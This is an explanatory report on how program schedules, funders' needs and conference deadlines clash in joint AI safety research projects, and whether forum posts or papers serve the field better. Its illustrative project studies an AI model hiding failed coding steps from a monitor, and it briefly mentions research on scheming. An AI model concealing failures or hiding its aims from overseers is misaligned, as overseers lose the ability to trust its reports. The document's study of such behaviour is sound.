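# Mismatched deliverables and timelines in joint projects between academics and AI safety organizations

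## Who runs these joint projects, and what must each partner produce?

University departments, nonprofits and the companies that build AI models all do AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many projects mix these groups. A professor and a student may work with a nonprofit, or a company researcher may guide a newcomer through a three-month program. The partners usually agree on the research question, but they agree less often on the deliverable, the output each of them must have when the project ends. The professor and the student nearly always need a peer-reviewed paper at a machine learning conference. The others may need only a post on a web forum or a report for colleagues, and some need no fixed output.

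### The partners

A university pays a professor's salary, and a professor without tenure must pass a single review of their whole record to keep the job permanently. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* require candidates to excel in both teaching and scholarship. Colleagues also value service, and outside experts in the candidate's sub-field write letters about the research. Peer-reviewed papers are an important part of the record, and the department regards conferences as the typical premier place to publish them. Swarthmore is a small liberal arts college that makes explicit allowance for teaching, so a large research university probably gives papers more weight.

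PhD students face the same test over a shorter period. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a whole PhD yields two or three papers in some areas of computing, while in others a student may publish several a year. Where two or three is the norm, a student who spends a year on a project and gets no paper out of it has lost a large part of a thesis. The stipend doesn't make up for that loss. The average computer science stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Much of the reward for publishing is the job it helps the student get later.

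Safety organizations (nonprofits, mentorship programs and institutes whose purpose is to reduce risks from AI) answer to different people than academics do. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research depend largely on donors, because government agencies have shown little interest in funding this work. The most prominent donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, the donor had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, some of it at universities. These donors give because they worry about the risks, so a nonprofit has to show them progress in reducing those risks. A conference paper can be evidence of that, but so can a safety test that a company adopts or a post that changes what other researchers work on.

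Mentorship programs pair newer researchers, the participants, with experienced mentors for a fixed period. MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, has supported over 500 participants since late 2021. For its next 12-week round, which starts in January 2027, MATS offers participants $6,400 a month, housing, meals and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month of computing. It formally requires only two milestones, which in the past have been a research plan and then a poster at a closing symposium. Participants can apply for an extension of six to twelve more months of funded work, and about three quarters of them continue. Admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the two milestones.

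None of this requires anyone to write a conference paper. Yet MATS advertises more than 215 publications in four years and over 17,000 citations, alongside the 75% of its pre-2026 alumni who now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The program counts papers across hundreds of participants, so it does well if a fair share of projects produce papers, while a PhD student has only one project to count.

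The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time, and it asks for less time than MATS. For its spring 2026 round of more than 130 projects, SPAR told applicants to expect 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, or about 65 to 260 hours in total. MATS normally requires 40 hours a week, which comes to 480 hours over twelve weeks. *Mentor*, a 2025 call for SPAR mentors, described the work as voluntary and listed mandatory midterm and final reports and an optional poster session. Graduate students and academics may apply to SPAR as mentors, so in some joint projects an academic runs the program's side.

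SPAR projects vary in what they produce. SPAR reports that ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, have accepted past projects. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research offered a project on how countries should prepare for losing control of AI systems. The SPAR listing gives its expected output as a proof of concept for a policy framework in critical infrastructure.

Safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are at the high end of the pay scale. They often have better access to the newest models than academics do, and their employers have products to sell. A finding that changes how the company trains or releases a model is useful even if no outsider ever reads it. Publication is secondary and requires company clearance, in which the firm checks a paper before release. Many mentors at MATS come from these companies, so an employer's rules can affect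 a project that appears to involve only a nonprofit and a student.

### How a conference paper comes about

The three most important annual conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their procedures have the same stages but differ in detail.

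Authors register a title and abstract two to eight days before the paper is due. Reviewers at ICLR use the abstracts to bid for the papers they want to read. The organizers also close the author list when abstracts are due.

The full paper comes next. NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text, plus references, optional technical appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. ICML allows eight pages of main text. All three conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, so authors must remove anything that identifies them. Papers that break these rules can be desk-rejected, which means they are refused without full review. ICML also requires authors to support every claim with reproducible experiments or sound theory, and to relate their work to earlier research. Meeting these two requirements can easily take longer than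 getting the result.

The reviewers are other researchers, who work unpaid. At NeurIPS each reviewer scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall mark from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, then writes an initial assessment to tell the authors what could still change the outcome. The area chair may say that the objections are too large to fix in time, list questions the authors must answer, or, for a few papers, say that only small clarifications remain. In 2026 authors received their reviews eleven weeks after the paper deadline.

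NeurIPS authors may then respond with up to 10,000 characters per review and may report new results, but they cannot upload a new version of the paper. After several days of discussion with the authors, the reviewers and area chair confer without them. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion and gives them a tenth page for the changes. Under either system, the team needs someone who is free to run extra experiments at short notice, months after the team thought the work was finished.

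Area chairs finalize decisions with more senior colleagues. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track papers (24.52%) in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A team should therefore plan for a rejection and a second attempt unless it has a particular reason to think its paper stands out.

After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final "camera-ready" version with their names restored, an extra page and changes that answer the reviewers. NeurIPS also requires a statement of funding and competing interests, so a joint team has to disclose a nonprofit's grant or a paid role at an AI company. At least one author must register, and somebody must present the paper in person. On the 2026 NeurIPS calendar, decisions came 20 weeks after submission. The planned wait is about 12 weeks for ICLR's 2027 meeting and a little over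 14 weeks for ICML.

### Why the credit goes to conferences

Hiring committees in most sciences look for journal articles, but computer science departments have had to explain for decades that their field works differently. The Computing Research Association's 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* warned that committees that count only journal articles miss significant evidence of accomplishment, because the field prefers conference publication. Amato and colleagues, writing for the same association in 2025, call rigorously reviewed conferences the primary venue for computing research, on par with journals or preferred to them. Part of the prestige comes from low acceptance rates, which they mention can be below 20%, though NeurIPS accepts about one in four submissions.

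The same document lists software, datasets, benchmarks and early dissemination among the other ways to share research. A department that followed it could give some credit for a preprint or even a forum post. But a junior researcher can't count on that credit, because the people who will judge their record may work elsewhere and have a narrower view of what counts.

The organizers of ICLR write that peer review identifies valuable work and improves it, but also helps institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. A paper's true impact may take years to show, and institutions can use acceptance to judge it in the meantime. Research centers also publicly count their accepted papers. On December 4, 2026, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced that its researchers had 110 papers at that month's NeurIPS, and it counted the 94 in the main program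 separately from the 16 at workshops.

Researchers also still publish in journals. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from three journals in its December program, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. These journals accept papers year-round. Like the three conferences, they are archival venues, which means that acceptance counts as formal publication and authors cannot publish the same paper elsewhere.

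### The other outlets

LessWrong is a public discussion forum that grew out of the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning. Many alignment researchers use it as a meeting place. Its smaller offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, has stricter membership rules. Transformer reports that newcomers must first earn existing members' trust, typically by posting good work on LessWrong, and that a professional job in alignment is not enough by itself. Here, "forum post" means a write-up on either site, which authors publish without formal review and readers argue with in the comments.

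arXiv is an online repository where researchers in many sciences post papers before peer review or without it. Such a paper is a preprint. It looks like a conference paper and may later become one, and in machine learning it is often the version people actually read. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter already.

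An internal report goes to colleagues, a funder or a program's staff. It can include half-finished results and sensitive details, and it may never become public.

Workshops fall between the informal outlets and the conferences. They are small meetings, usually attached to a conference. Most are non-archival, meaning they review and present papers without formally publishing them. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for December, and each one that takes papers runs its own call for submissions. The *Instructions* for one of them set a four-page limit and promise three double-blind reviews, which is a real check, though on a paper much shorter than a conference paper.

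The table sets the five outputs side by side. The entries on credit are rough, since committees and employers differ.

| Output | Time from finished draft to release | Who checks the work | Who gives credit for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Hours or days | Readers, in public comments after release | Safety researchers, safety organizations and some donors; academic committees rarely |
| Internal report | Days, to a limited circle | Colleagues, the mentor or program staff | The employer, program or funder that asked for it |
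| Preprint | Days | No referees; readers afterwards | Researchers who read and cite it; committees usually less than for an accepted paper |
| Workshop paper | About a month to a decision | A few volunteer reviewers | Safety organizations, and academic committees to a modest degree |
| Conference paper | 12 to 20 weeks to a decision, longer after a rejection | Several reviewers and an area chair | Hiring, tenure and grant committees; safety organizations as well |

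### An illustrative project

Suppose a professor, a PhD student and a researcher at a safety nonprofit want to know whether one AI model can detect when another hides failed steps in its coding work. The nonprofit researcher acts as mentor, and the student runs the experiments through a part-time, three-month program that requires a final report.

The mentor and the professor first disagree about scope. The mentor wants to try the newest models and a dozen ways of hiding a failure, to see which ones look dangerous. The professor wants a single claim, tested against existing detection methods and over repeated runs, because reviewers will ask for that. They compromise on four ways of hiding a failure.

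In week eight, the monitoring model misses almost half of the hidden failures. The mentor wants to post this result on LessWrong within days because contacts at an AI company are about to rely on a similar monitor. The student has seen the number change between runs and would rather not commit to it publicly yet. The professor worries that a signed post could compromise anonymous review.

The program ends in week twelve with a final report, which gives the mentor what the nonprofit needed. The student has perhaps half a paper, which still lacks the comparisons and the section on earlier research, and the next conference deadline is two months away. The program's computing budget has also ended, so the professor has to find money for any further computing.

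They argue briefly about whether the nonprofit engineer who built the test environment should be an author, but they submit on time. Eleven weeks later, two reviewers ask for results on a model that came out after the deadline, and the authors have five days to draft a first reply. By then the mentor is busy with another project, and the student runs the new experiments alone.

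## Why do program schedules and conference deadlines fail to line up?

The three main conferences each take papers once a year. In 2026 full papers were due on January 28 for ICML, May 6 for NeurIPS and September 25 for ICLR, and the next ICML deadline is January 22, 2027. The deadlines are 14 to 20 weeks apart. A mentorship round lasts 10 to 14 weeks, so a project that starts soon after one deadline could finish before the next with some weeks left for writing. ICML grants no extensions, so a team that misses its deadline, even by an hour, has to wait for the next conference.

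Programs and conferences set their dates for different reasons. MATS announced its first autumn round, part of a move to three rounds a year, with the stated aim of expanding research capacity and developing more talent. Summer rounds presumably also suit students on vacation. Conference organizers have to set submission deadlines by counting back from the week of the meeting.

### Where the deadlines fell

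MATS ran its Summer 2025 program for ten weeks, from June 16 to August 22. On the last day, MATS held a symposium with ten short talks and a poster session for every project. The NeurIPS deadline had passed on May 15, a month before anyone arrived. The next one was ICLR's, and ICLR's *Call for Papers* set it for September 24, nearly five weeks after the symposium. Abstracts were due on September 19, exactly four weeks after it. A participant therefore had 14 weeks between arriving and the deadline, and the program covered ten of them. (NeurIPS had also suggested August 22 as the due date for workshop papers, so some participants had a poster and a short paper due on the same day.)

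SPAR had the opposite problem. Its spring 2025 round ran from February 10 to May 17, and the NeurIPS paper deadline fell two days before the end. Abstracts were due on Sunday, May 11, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025*. SPAR (2025) held its Demo Day, an online event showing more than 40 projects, on the same day. Teams had over 13 weeks between their first meeting and the paper deadline, but they worked part-time, so to meet it they had to write the paper while still running experiments. Those who missed it waited more than 18 weeks for ICLR.

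SPAR also advertised that projects from this round had been accepted at conferences such as ICML. But the ICML deadline was January 30, eleven days before the round began, so the accepted projects were probably workshop papers or had started earlier.

Later rounds look much the same. MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives a start date three days after the ICLR deadline. An ICLR deadline fell in the second week of SPAR's fall 2025 round, and a NeurIPS deadline fell in the last two weeks of its spring 2026 round.

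| Round | Dates | Deadline just before or during the round | Next deadline after the round | Time from end of round to next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR spring 2025 | Feb 10 – May 17, 2025 | NeurIPS, 2 days before the end | ICLR, Sept 24 | 18 weeks, 4 days |
| MATS Summer 2025 | June 16 – Aug 22, 2025 | NeurIPS, 32 days before the start | ICLR, Sept 24 | 4 weeks, 5 days |
| SPAR fall 2025 | Sept 15 – Dec 20, 2025 | ICLR, 9 days after the start | ICML, Jan 28 | 5 weeks, 4 days |
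| SPAR spring 2026 | Feb 16 – May 16, 2026 | NeurIPS, 10 days before the end | ICLR, Sept 25 | 18 weeks, 6 days |
| MATS Summer 2026 | June 1 – Aug 21, 2026 | NeurIPS, 26 days before the start | ICLR, Sept 25 | 5 weeks |
| MATS Autumn 2026 | Sept 28 – Dec 4, 2026 | ICLR, 3 days before the start | ICML, Jan 22 | 7 weeks |
| MATS Winter 2027 | Jan 19 – Apr 10, 2027 | ICML, 3 days after the start | NeurIPS, probably in May | About 4 to 5 weeks |

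MATS rounds are reasonably well timed, starting close to one conference deadline and ending a month or two before the next. But the team has to write the paper in that last month or two, after losing the stipend, the office and most of the mentor's time.

MATS's winter round starts on January 19, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, five days after the January 14 deadline for ICML abstracts. If ICML keeps its 2026 rule that the author list closes at the abstract deadline, a new participant can't join a paper that their mentor is about to submit.

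### One project from its first day to a decision

Ha (2025), writing for MATS, gave the Summer 2026 dates for one group of mentors as June 1 to August 21, which is twelve weeks. In a group that pools mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, MATS gives participants about a week to try out ideas and assigns projects in the second week, leaving roughly eleven weeks for research.

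The nearest deadline is for ICLR 2027, but ICLR has published two sets of dates. Its July 2026 author guidelines list September 16 for papers and December 9 for decisions, a wait of 84 days. Its home page and call for papers both list September 25 and December 16, a wait of 82 days. The later dates are more likely to be right, since two official pages agree on them.

Our participant has four weeks after the program before the abstract is due, and five to finish the paper. The MATS extension phase typically starts about two weeks after the main program, so anyone admitted to it has funding again for the last three weeks. Participants who aren't admitted have to find their own time and compute.

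They could also wait. ICLR advises first-time authors to keep working if they are not completely certain everything in the paper is correct. It also keeps every submission online with the authors' names, even after a rejection, so a rushed paper can embarrass its authors for years. But waiting for ICML would delay submission by 17 weeks.

Suppose the participant submits to ICLR anyway. Reviews arrive on November 5, discussion runs until November 18, and the decision is due on December 16. The paper will probably be rejected, since ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Even excluding the more than 5,000 papers that were withdrawn, the acceptance rate was only about 39%.

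After a rejection in December, the authors can revise the paper and submit it to ICML by January 22. The reviews arrived in November, so they have eleven weeks to address the objections if they start at once. ICML plans to announce its decisions on May 3, 2027, 48 weeks after the participant's first day, and the main program paid for twelve of those weeks.

A six-month extension, from early September to early March, doesn't cover the gap either. In 2026, ICML authors received their reviews on March 24 and had to respond by March 30, according to AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*. On a similar schedule in 2027, the participant would be answering reviewers about three weeks after the funding ended. A twelve-month extension would be long enough.

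### Resubmitting within days

The organizers of ICML 2026 set their full-paper deadline for January 28, after ICLR's planned decision date of January 25. The order matters because the rule against dual submission bars authors from having substantially the same paper under review at two venues at once. ICML told authors that the rule would apply from the full-paper deadline, so they could submit an abstract to ICML while the paper was still under review at ICLR.

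A team could register an ICML abstract by January 23 and wait two days for the ICLR decision. It could then withdraw the abstract if ICLR accepted the paper, or upload the revised paper within three days if ICLR rejected it. If the ICML paper deadline had come before the ICLR decision, the team would have had to either withdraw the paper from ICLR before knowing the decision or wait 14 weeks for NeurIPS.

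ICML announced its 2026 decisions six days before the NeurIPS deadline, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* scheduled decisions for September 24, one day before ICLR papers were due. In principle, a paper can go from one conference to the next all year. This works well for a professor with a permanent lab, but it is much less useful to a team that met through a program and has since scattered, because someone has to keep revising the paper before the decision comes.

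Conference organizers know how much their conferences depend on each other. In November 2025, a software flaw exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than ten thousand ICLR papers. The organizers considered restarting the reviews with new people but, according to ICLR, decided against it because of the extra reviewing load and the effect on other conferences. They gave area chairs until January 6 to write their assessments and still aimed to announce decisions before January 26. A delay of even a few days would have made it too late to resubmit to ICML.

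### Are conferences too slow for AI safety?

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

Across the six conferences from NeurIPS 2025 to ICML 2027, the planned wait from paper deadline to decision ranges from 82 days at ICLR 2027 to 141 days at NeurIPS 2026. An estimate of three months is therefore about right for the fastest conferences but too short for the others. It also leaves out the wait for a deadline. A team that finished a paper on May 7, 2026, the day after the NeurIPS deadline, could not submit to ICLR until September. It won't get a decision until December 16, almost 32 weeks after finishing the paper, even with no earlier rejection.

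Academics reply that nobody has to wait for the conference to read the paper. Adam Gleave made this point when he remarked that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter already. ICLR and ICML both let authors post preprints during review, so other researchers could have read the paper finished on May 7 within days. Gleave seems to be right about readers of big papers, but a newcomer's preprint may get very little attention until a conference accepts it.

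Even with a preprint, however, a student who needs an accepted paper for a thesis or a job application has to wait until December. Researchers also still have to write the paper. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, told Transformer that people who expect AI to match human abilities within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing". Someone who thinks that way will object to the five weeks of writing after a MATS summer as much as to the 82 days of review.

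### When the safety partner moves on first

Mismatched schedules can also hurt the academic. A nonprofit that decides a question no longer matters can move its researcher to something else within a week, since finishing the paper may be a poor use of its donors' money. But a student collaborator needs the project to continue until a conference deadline, because the paper can still count toward a thesis.

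The harm from abandoning a project depends on when it happens. Programs encourage changes of mind at the start, when little is lost. MATS participants can drop an idea after the trial week, and SPAR mentors can decide not to run a project after looking at the applications. But if the nonprofit researcher leaves in early April 2026, a month before the NeurIPS deadline, the student has two options. The student can try to finish alone, possibly without the model access or test environment that the nonprofit provided, or start a new project and aim for ICLR in September. Starting over delays the acceptance decision by twelve weeks, from September 24 to December 16, and discards the months of work already done.

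Companies also change their research priorities. The publication Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal parts. The change followed a surge of trainees into the field. A PhD student two years into the subject can't switch as easily as a company can reassign its staff, which is one reason for a student to ask early who will finish the paper if priorities change.

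### The May 2024 deadlines

At MATS, deadlines have fallen in the middle of a funded period. Its main program before the 2024 extension phase lasted ten weeks, and by the end participants generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum and were far from having results strong enough to publish. The extension ran from April 1 to July 25 and had 36 participants, most of them in London or working remotely.

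NeurIPS papers were due on May 22, a little over seven weeks into the extension, and submissions to an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability were due on May 29. The MATS retrospective describes such deadlines as important milestones that shaped participants' focus and approach. Research managers, who help participants plan and carry out their projects, met with participants weekly and gave more of their attention to conference papers. Mentors were usually available less often than before, and alumni advised later participants to plan for a mentor's absence.

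Participants had a lot of freedom in this phase, and some found it isolating. Suggestions that MATS collected from participants included adding soft deadlines and matching the program and the scope of projects to the conference calendar. MATS said it was considering milestones of this kind. The surveys were small, with 16 responses near the end of the extension and 18 about five months later, and people who had done well may have been more likely to answer. But MATS staff reported hearing much the same in informal conversations with alumni.

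## Is a conference paper worth the time when a forum post would do?

A team can avoid the conference calendar by publishing its results in a forum post, which can go up within days. The safety researchers most likely to use the results will probably see them there. People in AI safety have argued for years about whether a team should also spend the time on a paper. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, made the case for papers in a 2023 post on LessWrong, and its long comment thread contains most of the arguments on both sides.

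### Krueger's case for papers

Krueger urged safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies to write up their work for machine learning venues. Transformer lists the three reasons they gave him for not doing so: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger condensed a few conversations into one dialogue, so his post doesn't show how common these reasons are.

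He answered that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were taking safety more seriously as models improved. Those who couldn't write papers could learn, or hire someone who could. He had no such answer to the lack of time and motivation, which seemed to him to be an incentive problem. He concluded that funders should make funding conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and judge.

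One commenter objected that thousands of academics already have to publish papers, and asked what a dozen more academics would add. The reply was that nobody funds those academics to produce the right kind of output. But a funder should require papers only if they are worth more than whatever the researchers would otherwise do, which is the point in dispute.

In a joint project, two of the three reasons mostly disappear, because the academic partner knows how to write a paper and has colleagues whom the nonprofit has never met. The lack of time remains, and the work tends to fall on the student.

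Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a researcher's work. Newcomers to the topic have to talk to that researcher, and more skilled people are less likely to find the work and show that it is wrong or do it better. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, only pointing out that incentives can affect people indirectly.

Several commenters found it implausible that researchers post only on forums to protect their position. Anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge for access. A researcher who only posts on a forum also risks losing credit to someone who publishes the same idea formally. One critic suggested a simpler bias, that people exaggerate the time and effort academic writing takes because they find it boring and frustrating.

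Boredom seems a more likely motive than fear of competition, but the effect Krueger described doesn't depend on the motive. A post full of in-group jargon is free to read but hard for an outsider to check or build on. One commenter who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning disliked academic style but often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand, and had heard the same from colleagues.

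### How much time a paper takes

The main argument against Krueger is that the time spent on a conference paper could go to other research. The commenter who pressed this argument hardest had worked full-time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. This commenter thought that, for some projects, aiming for a conference would halve the research a team gets done and shares with other safety researchers. The loss could be larger if wanting a paper changed what the team worked on.

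Other people give much lower figures. One researcher who wanted safety nonprofits to communicate more with academics estimated that turning a rough write-up that close collaborators can follow into a peer-reviewed publication can take 10 to 20% of a project's time. For a full-time MATS participant, that would be 48 to 96 hours out of 480. For a SPAR participant working five hours a week, it would be 7 to 13 hours, which is clearly too little to write a conference paper. The percentage can't hold for small projects because a paper takes a minimum amount of work, however short the research was.

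In the one case with logged hours, two researchers turned a conceptual forum post about why people work on the theory of AI agents into a preprint. The lead author had spent less than 20 hours writing the post, though most of the thinking had happened earlier in a larger project. Converting it took the lead author 89 hours, and the coauthor estimated another 20 to 60. That is at least five times as long as writing the post, before any peer review. The coauthor thought much of the time had gone into improvements such as new text, figures and citations, but that the scholarly style and the struggle with page margins had added nothing of substance.

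The high and low estimates may both be right, for different kinds of work. A team that has run machine learning experiments already has much of what a reviewer will ask for, while one with a conceptual argument may have to rebuild that argument.

Steven Byrnes (2024), a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia* that some of the extra work is for show. His example is a simple idea that Abram Demski explained in a couple of sentences of a 2018 blog post. Some months later, a DeepMind group published a 36-page paper that, in Byrnes's view, came to basically the same conclusion. He grants that the paper's extra length added something, but he thinks Demski's sentences would have helped most readers at least as much, and that no peer-reviewed venue could have published them.

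Byrnes's other example is weaker. He first wrote that a 22-page paper by Rohin Shah, Stuart Russell and others would have made a nice little blog post, but apologized after Shah replied that a post would not have been much shorter. Reviewers had criticized the paper mostly for lacking novelty and surprise. One complained that the main text had no computational results but didn't explain how they would have helped. The case is better evidence that reviewers can undervalue a useful clarification than that papers are padded.

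The time estimates above also leave out rejection. *Throwback Thursday*, an essay by a machine learning academic, describes a "messy middle" of papers whose acceptance is practically a coin flip. If each submission were an independent coin flip, these papers would need two submissions on average, and one in four would be rejected the first two times.

### Comments compared with peer review

Readers of a forum post criticize it in public, often within hours. One commenter, who had left neuroscience to publish on LessWrong, argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, so other readers never learn what they thought. Byrnes similarly complains that academic researchers very often read an article and decide it is wrong but hardly ever say so publicly, and a formal reply is apparently slow and miserable to write.

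Peer review also misses serious errors. Byrnes quotes a 2018 interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the donor now called Coefficient Giving, described David Roodman's review of research on prisons and crime. Roodman had re-examined the best and most prestigious studies and found fatal flaws in about half. The donor had the review on its website, but many journals had rejected it by the time of the interview. This is one case from another field, told by the person who commissioned the work, but a careful report without peer review seems to have caught mistakes that referees missed.

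Overworked machine learning academics increasingly hand their reviewing to ChatGPT, according to Transformer, and ICML has added a statement to its ethics page condemning the practice.

A conference assigns several reviewers to every paper that meets its rules, including one by an unknown student, while a newcomer's forum post may get no expert criticism at all. The people who do comment on a post may also share the author's assumptions. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry about this in research on scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims. They write that a small set of overlapping authors from one tight-knit community produces most of the claims, which invites groupthink, and they compare the field to research on ape language 50 years ago. Many of those claims appeared in papers, so avoiding forums wouldn't have solved the problem, but a conference reviewer is more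 likely than a forum commenter to come from outside the community.

The choice of outlet also affects the academic's reputation. Krueger has written that some claims common on LessWrong lead established researchers to conclude that its users are very confident and know very little. A professor who needs those researchers' respect may not want a joint project to appear only on LessWrong.

### Is publication a public good?

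One defender of Krueger argued that publication is a public good. The author spends the time, but most of the benefit goes to other researchers and the public, so authors who consider only their own benefit will publish too rarely. An author whose goal is safe AI should count the benefit to the whole field.

Suppose a conference paper takes 100 hours more than a forum post, and its clearer writing saves each serious outside reader two hours. The field saves time overall if the paper has more than 50 such readers, even though the author gets none of that time back, but loses 90 hours if it has only five.

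The opponent with the two years of unpublished alignment work replied that incentives push researchers to publish too much. Researchers get grants, jobs and status for visible signs of progress, whether or not they have made any. Academics complain about colleagues who oversell results or split them into too many papers. The opponent also distinguished three tasks: working something out, explaining it to other safety researchers, and explaining it to the wider machine learning community. Donors who worry about AI risk may give little credit for the third, but academics who share the worry do it all the time. Good ideas would spread through these academics, and the safety community might already be spending too much effort on explaining its work to the wider field.

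The defender agreed that people put too much effort into visible signs of progress. But researchers who never face review can also wrongly believe they are making progress, when a referee would quickly show that their work is incomplete or a duplicate. Many forum posts are also unclear even to safety researchers, and a clearer post would take much less work to turn into a paper later.

The incentives to write a paper seem to differ between collaborators. The student and the professor benefit a lot personally from a paper, so they may want one even when the field gains little from it. The nonprofit researcher benefits less and may skip a paper that many outsiders would have used. When they work together, the student has a reason to do part of the work, and the nonprofit researcher may only need to spend a few days on the draft to make a paper possible.

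The public-good argument supports writing clearly and in public, which a team can also do with a post or a preprint. The team still has to ask what acceptance at a conference would add.

### How many people read papers closely?

The made-up calculation depends on the number of serious readers, and people in the thread disagreed about that mostly from personal experience. The same opponent reported reading papers in detail and contacting their authors, who sometimes said that nobody else had read them that closely except collaborators and referees. This commenter reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them for feedback, and was fairly confident that more of them knew the ideas than if the same time had gone into papers.

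The defender called the commenter's engagement with outsiders unusually proactive and thought the typical researcher would be better off doing as much. But the defender argued that engaging with outsiders without peer-reviewed papers is in many ways harder than publishing them. The commenter also had a PhD, and people early in their careers find it hard to be taken seriously without some visible record. This reply is fairly convincing for mentorship programs, where many participants have no such record, but less so for a senior researcher whom outsiders already know.

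Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that researchers have less reason to publish at NeurIPS or ICML if influence depends mostly on "how many Twitter likes you get". They would also have less reason to post on a forum, since they can link to either a paper or a forum post on social media.

Forum readers also miss a lot. *You should go to ML conferences* offers a personal guess that conferences have two to three times as much relevant safety work as someone would find by following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels. The guess covers "prosaic" safety work, which deals with AI systems built much like today's. The essay also warns that conferences have an even worse ratio of useful to useless material than LessWrong, so an important paper is easy to miss among thousands of posters.

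Acceptance doesn't guarantee contact with neighboring fields either. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In its network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups.

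All of these researchers had published at conferences, and many attend the same ones, yet they rarely worked together. But the study measures co-authorship, and people can read work by authors they would never write with. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints and did not look at forum posts, so their data can't show whether a paper attracts more outside readers than a post, or whether reviewers catch more errors than commenters.

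### The complaint about rediscovery

Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) are frustrated with the many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability who don't "meaningfully engage" with academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. A commenter on Krueger's post had noticed something similar on LessWrong, where people were discussing how to apply the mathematics of complex systems to language models as if nobody had tried it before.

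A team that rediscovers a method wastes weeks building something it could have looked up. The method can also end up with two names, so people who search for one don't find the work done under the other.

Forums may discourage comprehensive literature reviews. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia* had the impression that such reviews, which referees like, tend to lower a post's karma, the score that readers give it. This is only one person's view, but forum authors have no referee to make them look for earlier work, whereas ICML requires every paper to discuss it.

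A conference reviewer sees the paper only after the experiments are done. By then it is too late to keep the team from repeating earlier work, although the reviewer can still make the authors credit it. An academic partner who knows the literature can help much more in the first week of the project, even if the team never writes a paper.

The demand for novelty can also keep useful work from being treated as research. As a graduate student, Byrnes found that published explanations of how light behaves in stacks of thin films contained typos and that the available software had bugs. He wrote his own careful derivation and free software, but because the physics was probably more than a century old, he treated them as a hobby and left them out of his dissertation. He believes they probably did far more for solar cell research than his official solar projects. Redoing known work properly can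 be valuable, provided the author knows it isn't new and says so.

The two communities are also starting to mix. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that students looking for advisors had pushed some academics in their field to embrace mechanistic interpretability.

### arXiv as a middle course

The two main opponents in Krueger's thread agreed that posting a preprint on arXiv is often a good choice. It gives the work a standard format and a place in the academic literature without months of review.

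Google Scholar indexes preprints and counts their citations. A preprint also establishes who had an idea first, and academics are more comfortable citing one than citing a forum post. Some readers see only indexed work. One former consultant, who summarized evidence for companies and governments, almost always excluded anything that was not listed in Google Scholar or the publication databases.

Being listed doesn't guarantee attention. One preprint on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target, began as a forum post. The paper took its authors and their helpers about another hundred hours. It got seven citations in its first year and about 50 more after that. Two later preprints that also grew out of forum work had no recorded citations the year after they appeared.

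A preprint lacks referees' feedback and gives a student less credit than an accepted paper. ArXiv's volunteer moderators screen submissions and have refused forum posts that many safety researchers admired.

One forum post reported a study of grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. The author printed the post to a PDF and uploaded it to arXiv, but the moderators rejected it. One moderator apparently thought well of the content, so other researchers blamed the formatting. But the moderators also rejected a second version in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use, without giving a reason.

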